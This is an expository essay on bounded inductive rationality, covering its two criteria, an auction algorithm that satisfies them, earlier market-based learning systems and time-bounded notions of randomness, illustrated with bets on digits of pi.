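Suppose an agent follows the right policy in the bets on pi. It estimates 0.7 when it takes the safe option, which is correct, and a cautious 0.45 when it takes the digit. In even rounds the agent doesn't reject the hypothesis "take the digit, promise 0.49", because 0.49 is less than 0.7. In odd rounds it rejects the hypothesis, because 0.49 is more than 0.45, but it also takes the digit, so every odd round can serve as a test. The first five tests go as follows.

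| Round | Reward from the digit | Total of estimates minus rewards | Record of the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.98 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.35 | −1.47 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.80 | −1.96 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.25 | −1.45 |

After these rounds, the estimates from both the agent and the hypothesis look too high, although in the long run a digit is worth more than either 0.45 or 0.49.

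### The two conditions

A bounded inductive agent has to meet two conditions, and the first is that it does not overestimate on average in the limit. If eₜ is its estimate in round t, the average

[(e₁ − r₁) + (e₂ − r₂) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T

must end up no higher than zero. More exactly, for any positive margin, however small, the average must stay at or below that margin from some round on. Individual estimates can be far too high as long as others make up for them. The average may also stay below zero forever, if the agent keeps earning more than it expects.

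The other condition is that the agent covers every hypothesis in its class. The agent covers a hypothesis if it rejects the hypothesis in only finitely many rounds, or if the record tends to −∞ over the rounds in which it does so. In the second case, for any level, such as −100, the record must eventually be below that level whenever the agent rejects the hypothesis.

The agent in the table meets the first condition if half of the later digits are 1s, since it will then earn an average of 0.5 in odd rounds but expect only 0.45. But it fails to cover the hypothesis. Each further test adds an average of 0.01 to the record, so the record will return to about zero after another 145 tests and then keep rising. To meet the criterion, the agent has to raise its estimate for the digit to at least 0.49 and reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

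The condition requires a rejected hypothesis's record to fall without bound, so the agent has to keep testing a hypothesis for as long as it keeps rejecting it. If the record only had to be negative, the agent could stop testing after round 9 and reject the hypothesis forever on a record of −1.45, even if it was a good hypothesis that had a run of bad luck.

Each condition is easy to meet without the other. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, but it rejects every hypothesis that promises more than 0. An agent that always estimates 1 rejects nothing, so it covers every hypothesis without testing any, but if it earns 0.6 per round, it overestimates by 0.4. To meet both conditions, an agent must set its estimates high enough that no reliable hypothesis keeps exceeding them, and then earn that much.

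The agent can also ignore some hypotheses. Suppose the options are worth 1/3 and 2/3, and a hypothesis recommends the first and accurately promises 1/3. An agent that chooses the second option and expects 2/3 never rejects this hypothesis, so it doesn't need to test it.

### What each condition adds

Avoiding overestimation does not restrict the agent's choices. An agent can take the digit every round and alternate between estimates of 0 and 1, because its estimates and rewards will both average 0.5. It can also take the safe option every round and estimate that option's value from the previous round. Even an agent that does the reverse of the right policy avoids overestimation if it estimates 0.4.

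Now suppose the agent must also cover the hypothesis "take the safe option, promise xₜ". Its recommendation is poor in half of the rounds, but the safe option always yields exactly the promised xₜ. The hypothesis's record is therefore always zero on any test set and never falls, so the agent may reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimates must be at least 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds, and so average at least 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it must earn at least 0.5 on average.

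This rules out the reverse of the right policy, which earns only 0.4. It still allows always taking the safe option. It also allows always taking the digit, because the agent can report xₜ as its estimate and be right on average, though the estimate will be too low in odd rounds and too high in even ones.

The next hypothesis to cover is "take the digit, promise 0.49". If the agent rejected this hypothesis infinitely often, it would also have to test it infinitely often. The average reward from a test is 0.5, provided that the agent can't predict the digits and so chooses test rounds independently of them. The record would then rise by about 0.01 per test on average and could not fall without bound, so the agent may reject this hypothesis only finitely often.

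The agent's estimates must now eventually be at least 0.49 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds. They average at least 0.595, and the agent has to earn that much, while the most it can earn without predicting digits is 0.6. A wrong choice lowers its earnings by 0.2 on average in either kind of round, so in the long run it can choose wrongly in at most 2.5 per cent of rounds. Covering a hypothesis that promises 0.499 for the digit reduces this limit to 0.25 per cent. If the agent covers such hypotheses with promises arbitrarily close to one half, the share of wrong choices must shrink to zero.

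The promises stay just below one half because at exactly one half the record would depend too much on luck. Each test would raise or lower the record by 0.5, so if the digits behave like coin tosses, the record after 10,000 tests would typically be about 50 above or below zero. Promising 0.01 less per test adds 100 to the record over the same number of tests. After a million tests, this margin adds 10,000, while luck typically shifts the record by only about 500. The margin therefore guarantees that the record eventually rises, though a long unlucky run may come first.

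Low regret against these same hypotheses would not guarantee the right policy. Following either hypothesis in every round earns 0.5 on average, so an agent that earns 0.5 has no regret. The bounded inductive agent has to earn 0.6 because it can't ignore whichever hypothesis makes the higher credible promise in a particular round. Oesterheld tells Filan that hypotheses can specialize in particular rounds, for instance by promising something in one round out of 10,000 and zero in the rest. Low regret would require the same result only if the combined policy were added to the class.

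Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, compare this criterion with logical induction and describe the main results of both theories as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, which says that traders can't consistently beat the market with information that prices already reflect. In bounded inductive rationality, hypotheses take the place of traders, and a hypothesis beats the agent if its promised rewards exceed the agent's estimates and prove accurate.

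### What testing costs

A logical inductor can evaluate an unfamiliar trader with almost no effect on its prices, because the trader's budget is tiny, but a bounded inductive agent has to act on a hypothesis to test it. In Oesterheld's example, someone who ignores advice to exercise more never finds out whether the advice was good.

Some tests lose no reward because the agent would have made the same choice anyway, as in the table. But a hypothesis could recommend the digit only when the safe option is worth 0.7, promising 0.9 in those rounds and zero in the others. The agent can't estimate 0.9 in every even round without overestimating, so it must reject this hypothesis infinitely often and keep testing it. Testing in the rounds where the promise is zero doesn't help, because rewards are never negative and so the record can't fall there. The agent therefore has to take the digit in infinitely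 many rounds where the safe option is better.

The agent can keep its losses small by testing the hypothesis less often over time. If it tests in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it runs 19 tests in the first million rounds. Each test lowers its reward by 0.2 on average, for a total loss of 3.8 out of roughly 600,000. The record falls by an average of 0.4 per test, to about −7.6 by round one million, and keeps falling with further tests. Both conditions hold, and the average reward still approaches 0.6.

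However, the agent never stops making wrong choices, although their frequency tends to zero. Oesterheld points out that this is weaker than what a logical inductor achieves for a pseudorandom series, where the price converges to one half. Even in round one billion, we can expect a bounded inductive agent to choose well but can't rule out that this is a test round. If the stakes in that round are unusually high, a good long-run average doesn't prevent a large loss. The theory limits this loss to some extent by requiring all rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

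Covering hypotheses also takes computing power. Suppose the class contains every program that runs within a given time limit, and the agent itself runs within that limit. The class then includes a program that repeats the agent's own calculation. Whenever the agent has at least two options and an estimate below 1, this program recommends an option that the agent is about to pass over and promises a reward of 1. Otherwise it promises zero. The agent rejects this hypothesis in every round where it promises 1, but never tests it, because the recommendation always differs from the agent's choice. The hypothesis's record therefore stays at zero. If such rounds occur infinitely often, as they do in the bets on pi, the agent does not cover the hypothesis. So no agent can meet the criterion for all programs within a time limit while staying within the same limit.

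### Why hypotheses have to make promises

A simpler theory would drop the promises. The agent would try various policies and increasingly follow the ones that brought high rewards. Psychologists call this the law of effect. It doesn't require rewards for untaken options either. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, studied it as a way to learn in problems where the environment predicts the agent's choice.

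Oesterheld and colleagues reject it as a criterion of rationality because the agent may test a good policy mostly in bad rounds. In their example, every option is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent receives the number it picks. One policy picks the highest number, which is clearly better. The other picks the lowest number above one half, or the highest number available if none is above one half.

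Suppose odd rounds offer 0.2 and 0.4, and even rounds offer 0.6 and 0.9. Picking the highest number would earn 0.4 and 0.9 in turn, an average of 0.65. The other policy would earn 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.5. But if the agent tests the better policy only in odd rounds and the worse one only in even rounds, their test averages are 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, so by the law of effect the agent should follow the worse policy.

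Requiring the agent to test both policies in similar rounds might prevent this, but nobody can say in advance which similarities matter. Testing the policies in alternate rounds might work for one series of decisions, but it fails here. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, every deterministic rule for scheduling tests is biased in some series. For example, an environment could offer low numbers whenever the agent's schedule calls for testing the better policy.

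Testing at random would solve the problem for the same reason randomized controlled trials work. If the agent tosses a coin in each round to choose which policy to test, each policy will be tested about equally often in odd and even rounds, and their averages will approach 0.65 and 0.5. But this again relies on independent randomization, which Oesterheld and colleagues want to avoid.

Promises remove the bias without randomization. Suppose the better policy comes with a promise of 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. If the agent tests it only in odd rounds, it earns the promised 0.4 each time, so the record stays at zero and the low rewards no longer count against the policy. The agent may therefore reject the policy only finitely often, so its estimates must eventually be at least 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. It must then earn 0.65 on average, which it can do only by picking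 the highest number in nearly every round.

This protection depends on the hypothesis making the right promise for each round. Suppose the only hypothesis in the class that picks the highest number promises a constant 0.65. Its promise is correct on average, but each test in an odd round lowers its record by 0.25. An agent that tested it only in odd rounds could reject it forever and still meet the criterion.

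## Bounded inductive rationality: an auction that meets the criterion

An agent that meets the criterion has to keep testing every hypothesis it rejects, without letting promises that fail inflate its estimates. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this is possible by giving an algorithm that auctions the right to make the decision in every round. A hypothesis whose promises have mostly failed has little left to bid.

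### The rules

The hypotheses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each has an account that starts at zero, and the balance is the hypothesis's wealth. Each round has four steps.

1. Every hypothesis recommends an option, promises a reward, and bids the smaller of its promise and its wealth.
2. The highest bidder wins, and any rule may break ties. The agent takes the option that the winner recommends and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
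3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis, including the winner, gets a small allowance.

The payment is deducted from the winner's account and goes to nobody. Oesterheld and colleagues charge the winner its own bid because that is the simplest format, but they note that charging the second- or third-highest bid would also work.

The allowance can be any schedule that meets two conditions. Each hypothesis's allowance must add up to infinity over time, so that no hypothesis stays poor forever just because it has never won. But the total paid to all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, must tend to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues offer this example for hypothesis i in round n:

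allowance = 1/(n × i²)

Hypothesis 1 gets 1 in round 1, 1/2 in round 2, 1/3 in round 3, and so on. Its total grows without limit, though very slowly. In each round, hypothesis 2 gets a quarter as much as hypothesis 1, and hypothesis 3 gets a ninth as much. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, or about 1.645, all the hypotheses together get about 1.645/n in round n.

### Six rounds by hand

The bets on pi from the last section make a good test. The safe option is worth 0.3 in odd rounds and 0.7 in even rounds, and the digits in the first six rounds are 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Suppose there are only three hypotheses:

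- Bold (number 1) always recommends the digit and promises 1.
- Steady (number 2) always recommends the safe option and promises exactly what it pays.
- Cautious (number 3) always recommends the digit and promises 0.49.

Bold overpromises and has the largest allowance. Ties go to the lowest number. Bids and balances are listed in the order Bold, Steady, Cautious.

| Round | Safe option | Bids | Winner | Reward | Wealth after the round |
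|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | Bold | 0 | 1.00, 0.25, 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.00, 0.25, 0.11 | Bold | 0 | 0.50, 0.38, 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.17 | Bold | 0 | 0.33, 0.46, 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.33, 0.46, 0.20 | Steady | 0.7 | 0.58, 0.76, 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.58, 0.30, 0.23 | Bold | 0 | 0.20, 0.81, 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.25 | Steady | 0.7 | 0.37, 0.85, 0.27 |

In round 2, Bold can afford its full promise, so it bids 1 and wins. The digit is 0, so Bold receives nothing for the 1 it paid and is left with its allowance of 1/2. In round 3, it still promises 1 but can bid only 1/2.

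Steady first wins in round 4. It promises 0.7 but has only 0.46 to bid, so it profits by 0.24 when the safe option pays out. Any reliable hypothesis that is too poor to bid its full promise gets richer in this way with every win. By round 6 Steady can bid the full 0.7, and from then on it pays 0.7 and gets 0.7 back whenever it wins in an even round.

Cautious has to wait longer. Bold wins round 7 and loses its money again, and Steady wins round 8. In round 9, Bold is down to 0.268, Steady bids 0.300, and Cautious wins with 0.302. The digit is 1, so Cautious gains about 0.70 and can afford its full promise of 0.49 in round 11, when Bold bids 0.479. If the digit in round 9 had been 0, Cautious would have lost all its money and started again from its allowance.

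After eleven rounds the agent has reached the right policy, which is to take the digit in odd rounds and the safe option in even ones. It will still depart from this policy occasionally, because Bold's allowance keeps accumulating. Whenever the accumulated allowance exceeds 0.7 before an even round, Bold can outbid Steady and make the agent take the digit. These departures become rare because Bold's allowance totals only about 14.4 over the first million rounds.

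### Why the agent does not overestimate

The first condition in the criterion says that the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the limit. The proof is bookkeeping. Money enters the accounts in only two ways, as allowance and as reward, and leaves them only when a winner pays its bid. Since the winning bid is the agent's estimate,

total wealth = total allowance − total of (estimate − reward).

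No account can ever be negative, because a hypothesis never bids more than it has. Total wealth is therefore at least zero, which gives

(e₁ − r₁) + … + (e_T − r_T) ≤ total allowance paid in rounds 1 to T.

Dividing both sides by T turns the right-hand side into the average allowance per round, which tends to zero by the second condition on the schedule. The average overestimation is therefore at most zero in the limit.

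The six rounds above can serve as a check. The estimates add up to 3.24 and the rewards to 1.40, so the agent has overestimated by 1.84 in total. The three hypotheses have received 3.33 in allowance and hold 1.49 between them, also a difference of 1.84.

The argument doesn't depend on how the rewards are generated or on whether the hypotheses are any good. Even a thousand overpromising hypotheses can raise the agent's estimates only with money they have, and once they have lost it, they can get more only from the allowance.

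### Why a rejected hypothesis must have a bad record

The other condition, coverage, requires that if the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis's record over those rounds tends to −∞. The auction tests each hypothesis in the rounds that hypothesis wins, which is legitimate because the agent always follows the winner's recommendation.

A hypothesis can win with a bid below its promise, as Bold did in rounds 1, 3 and 5. Its record then includes the full promise, but only the bid is deducted from its account. After four tests by round 5, Bold has a record of −4 but has paid only 2.08. Oesterheld and colleagues' written proof sets wealth equal to allowance plus record, as if winners always paid their full promise. This equation is not quite right under their own update rule, but the proof still works with an inequality in its place.

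Take any hypothesis and let S be the allowance it has received before round T. Its wealth at the start of the round is S plus, for each test so far, the reward minus the bid. A bid is never higher than the promise, so each of these terms is at least the reward minus the promise, and therefore

wealth ≥ S + record, or record ≤ wealth − S.

Now suppose the agent rejects the hypothesis in round T, meaning that the promise is higher than the agent's estimate. The estimate is the highest bid, so the hypothesis must have bid less than it promised. The rules allow that only if its wealth was less than its promise. Promises are at most 1, so its wealth was below 1, and the record before round T was therefore below 1 − S.

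The hypothesis might still win round T with its reduced bid, which would add the reward minus the promise to the record. Because its wealth was less than that same promise, the new record is below the reward minus S, and rewards are at most 1 as well. In either case,

record after round T < 1 − S.

By the first condition on the allowance, S grows without limit over time. If the agent rejects the hypothesis infinitely often, the record in those rounds must therefore fall without limit, as coverage requires. The hypothesis must then also have won infinitely often, because a single test can lower the record by at most 1.

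The same inequality limits how long the agent can reject a reliable hypothesis. Steady's record is always zero, so the agent can reject it only while S is less than 1. Steady's allowance passes 1 after 31 rounds. From then on, the agent's estimate is at least the value of the safe option, whatever else is on the list.

### What the sample allowance costs in rounds

Oesterheld and colleagues prove what happens in the limit but give no figures for how long it takes. The figures that follow come from adding up the sample allowance, not from their paper.

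After 1,000 rounds, the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000 is 7.49. Multiplying it by 1.645 gives a total allowance of 12.3, so the agent overestimates its own reward by at most about 0.012 per round on average. After a million rounds, this bound falls to about 0.00002.

Coverage can take many rounds. Hypothesis 5 gets 1/25 of the harmonic sum, so if it has never won, it can't bid 1/2 until the sum reaches 12.5, which takes about 150,000 rounds. It can't bid 1 until the sum reaches 25, which takes about 40 billion.

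Suppose the first four hypotheses reliably earn the agent 0.5 per round, and hypothesis 5 would earn it 0.6. No hypothesis on the list can win with a bid below 0.5, so for 150,000 rounds the agent never tries hypothesis 5, and gives up about 15,000 in reward. The bound on overestimation doesn't prevent this, because the agent expects 0.5 and gets it.

Hypotheses further down the list need far more rounds. Hypothesis 10 needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to afford a bid of 1/2. Hypothesis 1,000,000, which is roughly where a list of programs sorted by length reaches 20 bits, needs a number of rounds with more than 200 billion digits. Luck can help, as it helped Cautious, but only if the competing bids sometimes drop very low.

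Much of this delay comes from the particular schedule, not from the auction. The proofs work just as well if n is replaced by its square root:

| Allowance in round n | Average overestimation after 1,000 rounds, at most | After 1,000,000 rounds, at most | Hypothesis 5 can bid 1/2 after | Hypothesis 10 can bid 1/2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | 0.012 | 0.00002 | about 150,000 rounds | about 3 × 10²¹ rounds |
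| 1/(√n × i²) | 0.10 | 0.003 | 49 rounds | 662 rounds |

The more generous schedule also gives bad hypotheses more money to waste. Bold would get about 2,000 over a million rounds instead of 14. That is only 0.002 per round, which seems worthwhile for testing hypothesis 5 after 49 rounds instead of 150,000. But even under this schedule, testing hypothesis one million would take about 6 × 10²² rounds.

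The order of the list would therefore matter about as much as the algorithm to anyone building such an agent. The theorem holds for every order, but a real agent will run for only enough rounds to test the first few dozen or few hundred hypotheses seriously, so the builder has to put the promising ones there. The order plays the role that a prior plays for a Bayesian agent, and the criterion does not specify how to choose it.

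### Running time

The auction described so far takes bids from infinitely many hypotheses in every round, which no computer can do. The algorithm can instead admit them gradually. A hypothesis that has received no allowance has no wealth and can't outbid anyone, so the algorithm can ignore it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest paying hypothesis i its 1/(n × i²) only in rounds after round i. In round 100, the algorithm then has to run only 99 programs. Both conditions on the allowance still hold, because each hypothesis misses only finitely many payments, and the rest still add up to infinity. However, hypotheses take longer to build up wealth. Hypothesis 5 misses its first five payments, which are the largest, and now needs about 1.5 million rounds instead of 150,000 to afford a bid of 1/2.

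The theorem covers any class that a program can list and whose members each run in O(g(t)) time, where g grows at least as fast as the logarithm of t. For such a class, the auction runs in

O(g(t) × q(t)) time,

where q can be any function that tends to infinity and is itself computable in O(g(t)) time, however slowly it grows. The factor q pays for two things. One is the number of hypotheses in the auction, which has to keep rising or some would never get in. The other is the fixed multiple that the O notation leaves out, because the class contains programs with multiples of every size. Comparing the bids and updating the accounts adds little.

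If g(t) is t², for example, the algorithm could admit hypotheses so slowly that q(t) is log₂ t. The agent would need about 20t² steps in round one million and about 30t² in round one billion. This is far less computation than AIXItl or a logical inductor needs. The auction achieves this by postponing nearly all hypotheses, which is why it needs the enormous numbers of rounds given above.

### Why the extra factor cannot go away

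Although q can grow as slowly as one likes, it can't stop growing, so the agent can't run within the same time limit as its hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with a diagonal argument. It uses the program from the last section, which repeats the agent's calculation, recommends a different option and promises a reward of 1. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that can always earn the maximum reward, but such an agent has nothing to learn.

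If this contrary program were on the list, the agent would need the program's bid to hold the auction, and the program would need the auction's result to make its bid, so neither could finish. The growing factor q prevents this, because a program limited to a fixed multiple of g(t) steps eventually has too few to imitate the agent. If g(t) is t² and q(t) is log₂ t, a contrary program with a budget of 20t² steps can imitate the agent until about round one million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). After that it runs out of time in every round, so it makes no promise.

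The same argument works without a time limit, so no computable agent can meet the criterion for the class of all computable hypotheses. This doesn't contradict the theorem on the auction, because that theorem requires a program that lists the class, and no program can list exactly those programs that always finish.

So an agent always needs slightly more computation than the hypotheses it has to cover. On a fixed computer, this means choosing a class of programs somewhat smaller than the computer could run, which seems a minor restriction.

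### Earlier learning systems built on markets

Computer scientists were building learning systems out of internal auctions decades before this theorem, but they were trying to solve a different problem, how to divide the credit for one reward among the many steps that led to it.

*Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes a system of simple rules, each with a condition and an action. A rule whose condition is met bids a fraction of its strength, a number that measures how useful the rule has been. More specific rules bid a larger fraction. The highest bidders act and pay their bids to the rules that set up the situation they acted on. When a reward arrives, the rules active at that moment share it. If a rule with strength 80 bids an eighth of it and wins, it pays 10 to the rules that acted before it, and it gains only if the rules that act after it, or the environment,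 pay it more than 10. The reward moves back along the chain of rules by about one step per repetition.

In Holland's system, a rule's strength is both its money and its forecast. In the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues, each hypothesis has wealth and a separate forecast, its promise, which can differ from round to round. The wealth only limits how far the agent believes the promise.

The Hayek machine, which the computer scientist Eric Baum developed in the 1990s, is closer to the auction. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a version in which each agent is a small program that, as in the auction, bids the smaller of its wealth and its estimate of what it can achieve. The winner pays the previous winner, acts, and collects any reward along with the next winner's bid. Rich agents create mutated copies of themselves,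 and the system removes agents that lose money.

They tested the Hayek machine on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. It has to copy the colours of the first stack onto the second by moving one block at a time, and it gets a reward only at the end. In its best run, it solved almost 90 per cent of puzzles with 200-block stacks in three colours, using hundreds of agents acting in turn. A neural network that they trained on an easier version could handle at most eight blocks. Both learners had a built-in function that counted the correctly placed blocks. Without it, the Hayek machine could handle stacks of about 50 blocks, and the network could handle four.

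Baum and Durdanovic also tested their system with some of its rules broken. When the system could create money, the agents learned to exploit that instead of solving puzzles. When money drained away too fast, the economy collapsed into essentially random agents. When winners were picked at random, with probability proportional to the bid, the system never got beyond six blocks. The allowance also creates money, but a hypothesis can't get a larger allowance by behaving differently, and the total allowance is what limits the agent's overestimation.

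The success was hard to repeat. In *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber rebuilt a later version of the Hayek machine with some changes, and it typically got stuck at stacks of five blocks. Five agents that they wired in by hand reached stacks of 30. When these agents could produce children, progress slowed sharply, even without mutations. They suspected the rule that new agents always bid slightly more than the current highest bid. This rule lets the system test new agents at once, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues' auction can make them wait for 150,000 rounds. But it also lets new agents keep interrupting agents that already work.

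*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule for newcomers in a market of language-model agents. The agents all run on one unchanging model and differ only in their instructions. On a standard set of mathematics problems, agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9 per cent correct to 57.0 per cent in the best run. The average was 43.9 per cent, below the 51.9 per cent that the same model scored working alone without that limit.

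They also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on a set of financial research questions. The full system averaged 52.5 per cent. It averaged 48.0 without auctions, and 26.0 without the step that replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions. In that experiment, finding better candidates mattered far more than the auction that chose among them. Oesterheld and colleagues' theorem assumes a fixed list of hypotheses, so it doesn't cover how to find better ones.

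Coverage requires testing failed agents forever, but all of these systems remove an agent when its money runs out, even if it was a good agent that had bad luck. However, they handle tasks in which the reward comes only after a long series of actions, whereas the auction of Oesterheld and colleagues treats each round as a separate task. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh report that a later variant of the Hayek machine has been proved optimal for such long tasks, but only when the market is in equilibrium. The bookkeeping proof for the single-round auction doesn't assume equilibrium, and it holds for any list of hypotheses, even if all of them are bad.

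## When a fixed digit may be treated as a coin toss

The argument that a bounded inductive agent learns the right policy for bets on pi assumed that the agent couldn't predict the digits and so chose its test rounds independently of them. A logical inductor needs a similar assumption before its prices for remote digits settle at 50 cents. But logic fixes every digit of pi, so calling the digits unpredictable needs some explanation.

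### Tests within a budget

If computing is unlimited, the digits of pi cannot be treated as coin tosses. In 1966, Per Martin-Löf defined an infinite sequence as random if it passes every statistical test a program can carry out. Equivalently, for every n, no program much shorter than n bits can print the sequence's first n binary digits. Pi fails this condition because a program of perhaps 2,000 bits can print its first million binary digits. The chance that a program that short could print the results of a million coin tosses is below 2⁻⁹⁹⁸⁰⁰⁰.

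Cryptographers use a weaker standard that counts only tests running in polynomial time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu et al., 2026) gives the example of JAX, a software library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a key called the seed. The seed and the position determine every number, just as logic determines every digit of pi. But if the cipher is sound, nobody without the seed can distinguish the numbers from coin tosses in a feasible time.

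Any fast program that uses such numbers also serves as a test of them. Finzi and colleagues mention quicksort, a sorting method that can make random choices. If it took noticeably longer with pseudorandom numbers than with real coin tosses, timing it would distinguish the two, which contradicts the assumption that no fast test can. Similarly, if an agent that bets on the numbers had average winnings noticeably different from what it would win on coin tosses, running the agent would be a successful test. An agent within the budget can therefore treat the numbers as coin tosses.

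Finzi and colleagues also measure how much of a string is random to an observer with limited time. The observer uses a program that runs within the limit and assigns a probability to every possible string. The best program minimizes the sum of its own length and the average number of bits needed to encode the string using its probabilities. For that program, the average number of bits is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the observer cannot predict. The program's length is the epiplexity, which measures the structure the observer can learn.

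Suppose a secure pseudorandom generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time faces only 256 bits of uncertainty, because the seed determines the whole output. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output's entropy is within a few bits of a million and there is almost no structure to learn.

These definitions average over randomly chosen seeds, but pi has no seed. The split between randomness and structure means little for one fixed string, because storing the string in a program takes about as many bits as encoding it as coin tosses. The bets on pi need a definition that applies to a single infinite sequence.

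### Selecting rounds in advance

Oesterheld and colleagues adapt an idea that Richard von Mises proposed in 1919. He called a sequence random if no system for choosing when to bet changes the long-run frequency of wins. Abraham Wald and Alonzo Church later worked out which systems to count, so the idea is called von Mises–Wald–Church randomness. Oesterheld and colleagues' version counts only systems that run within a time limit.

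Let yₜ be the payoff in round t and μₜ its stated mean, which is 0.5 for a binary digit. A selection rule decides before each payoff whether to pick the round. It can use any information available by then, including earlier rewards and any hints in the descriptions of the options. The sequence is random within the limit h(t) if, for every rule that runs in O(h(t)) time and picks infinitely many rounds,

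The average of yₜ − μₜ over the picked rounds up to T tends to 0 as T grows.

The printed definition leaves out the division, but the proof that uses the definition includes it. Without the division, no sequence of bits with mean 0.5 could qualify, not even real coin tosses. Each bit differs from 0.5 by one half, so the sum would change by one half at every picked round and never converge.

One permitted rule picks the even rounds in the series of digits at positions 2ᵗ, and these contained four of the five 1s in the first ten digits. This is weak evidence of a pattern, because ten coin tosses with five heads would split the heads at least that unevenly between even and odd tosses about one time in five. The definition also concerns only the long run.

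Another rule picks round t exactly when that round's digit is 1. The average payoff over the rounds it picks is 1, so the series is not random under any budget that allows this rule. The rule needs about 2ᵗ steps in round t, so a limit of t² steps soon excludes it. The definition is also stricter than normality, because Champernowne's number is normal, yet a fast rule could pick only its 7s.

### Betting instead of selecting

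Von Mises–Wald–Church randomness still allows some suspicious sequences. In 1939 Jean Ville showed that a sequence can satisfy it even though the running count of 0s never exceeds that of 1s. On such a sequence, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets $1 at even odds on a 1 every time never has less than $1. The lead of the 1s must also grow without limit. Otherwise some lowest lead would keep recurring, and the next digit after it would eventually always be 1. A selection rule could then pick out a sequence of only 1s, which the definition rules out. So the gambler becomes arbitrarily rich, but so slowly that the average gain per round tends to zero.

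A stronger definition, which Oesterheld and colleagues name after Claus-Peter Schnorr, rules out such sequences by considering betting strategies. A martingale is a function d that gives the gambler's capital after each finite string of bits. The capital can't be negative, and the bets must be fair:

d(w) = ½ d(w0) + ½ d(w1),

where w0 and w1 are the string w followed by a 0 or a 1. A gambler with $1.00 who stakes 10 cents on a 0 will have $1.10 or $0.90, which average $1.00. The sequence is random within the limit if no martingale computable within it reaches arbitrarily large capital. (Many textbooks call this computable randomness and use Schnorr's name for a related condition that also considers how fast the gambler's capital grows.)

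This definition offers another proof that an agent should value remote digits at 0.5. Suppose the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis "take the digit, promise 0.49". It can justifiably do so only if the hypothesis has a negative record, meaning that fewer than 49 per cent of its tests have produced a 1. A gambler could copy the agent's calculations and stake 2 per cent of its capital on a 0 whenever the agent was about to run a test. If 49 per cent of the digits tested were 1s, the gambler's capital would grow about 500-million-fold over 100,000 tests. The stake has to be small, because at 10 per cent the losses would outweigh the gains. If the digits are random in this sense, no such gambler can exist, so the agent must stop rejecting the hypothesis.

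The weaker definition is enough for the bounded inductive agent's main guarantee. Ville's gambler exploits what that definition misses, but his gain vanishes when averaged over the rounds, so it does not affect a criterion about average reward.

### Two guarantees for the bounded inductive agent

The first guarantee applies when every round offers an option that pays at least Lₜ whenever the agent takes it. Some program must also be able to find this option and compute Lₜ within the time limit that defines the hypothesis class. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the agent's average reward is then at least the average of Lₜ.

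The proof generalizes the argument about the hypothesis "take the safe option, promise xₜ". A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises Lₜ always earns at least what it promises. The agent's estimates must therefore eventually be at least Lₜ, and the agent's rewards must match those estimates on average.

The program needs to compute only the minimum payoff, which can be much easier than computing the actual payoff. For example, an option might pay 1 if a remote digit of pi is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0. Nobody can work out the digit, but a program can guarantee at least 0.5 without computing it.

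Oesterheld and colleagues interpret the result as protection against schemes for extracting money. Suppose a swindler offers the agent a new contract every round, so complicated that the agent can't work out what it is worth, and the agent can always decline and keep 0.6. The agent's average reward can't stay below 0.6 in the long run, however the swindler designs the contracts. De Finetti's bookmaker could exploit anyone who knew less mathematics than he did, but this guarantee holds even if the swindler knows every digit of pi. The agent can still lose in individual rounds.

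The second guarantee concerns an option with random payoffs. Suppose the payoffs' means μₜ are efficiently computable, the agent runs in O(h(t)) time, and the payoffs in the rounds when the agent takes the option are random within the limit h(t). Then, as the number of rounds goes to infinity, the agent's average reward is at least the average of μₜ.

1. Take a small margin ε and suppose the agent infinitely often rejects the hypothesis that recommends the option and promises μₜ − ε. To cover the hypothesis, the agent must test it infinitely often, and its record must fall without limit.
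2. The agent decides which rounds are tests as part of its own computation. Its test schedule is therefore a selection rule within the limit h(t), so over the tests the average of reward minus μₜ tends to zero.
3. The average of reward minus promise then tends to ε. The record eventually becomes positive and stays positive, which contradicts step 1.

So the agent's estimates must eventually be at least μₜ − ε, for every positive ε, and its rewards must match its estimates on average.

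In the example of the option that pays 1 or 0.5, suppose the alternative always pays 0.6. The first guarantee requires the agent to average at least 0.6. If the digits are random within the agent's limit, the second guarantee raises this minimum to 0.75, which the agent can earn only by choosing the uncertain option in nearly every round.

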